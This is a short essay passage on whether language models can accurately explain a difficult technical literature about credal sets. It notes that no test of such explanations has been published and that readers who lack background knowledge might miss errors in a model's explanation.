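In 2022 some commenters expected that language models would soon do part of the explaining. A reader who is stuck on the termite problem can now ask a model to go through it as many times as necessary. But nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately models explain this literature, or of what readers learn from them. The literature is hard for models to explain accurately because the same object has had several names and the posts that explain it best contain errors. Gelb's readers caught the mistake about the set of policies because they knew some topology. Someone who needs a model to explain what a credal set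 is would be unlikely to notice a similar mistake in the answer.
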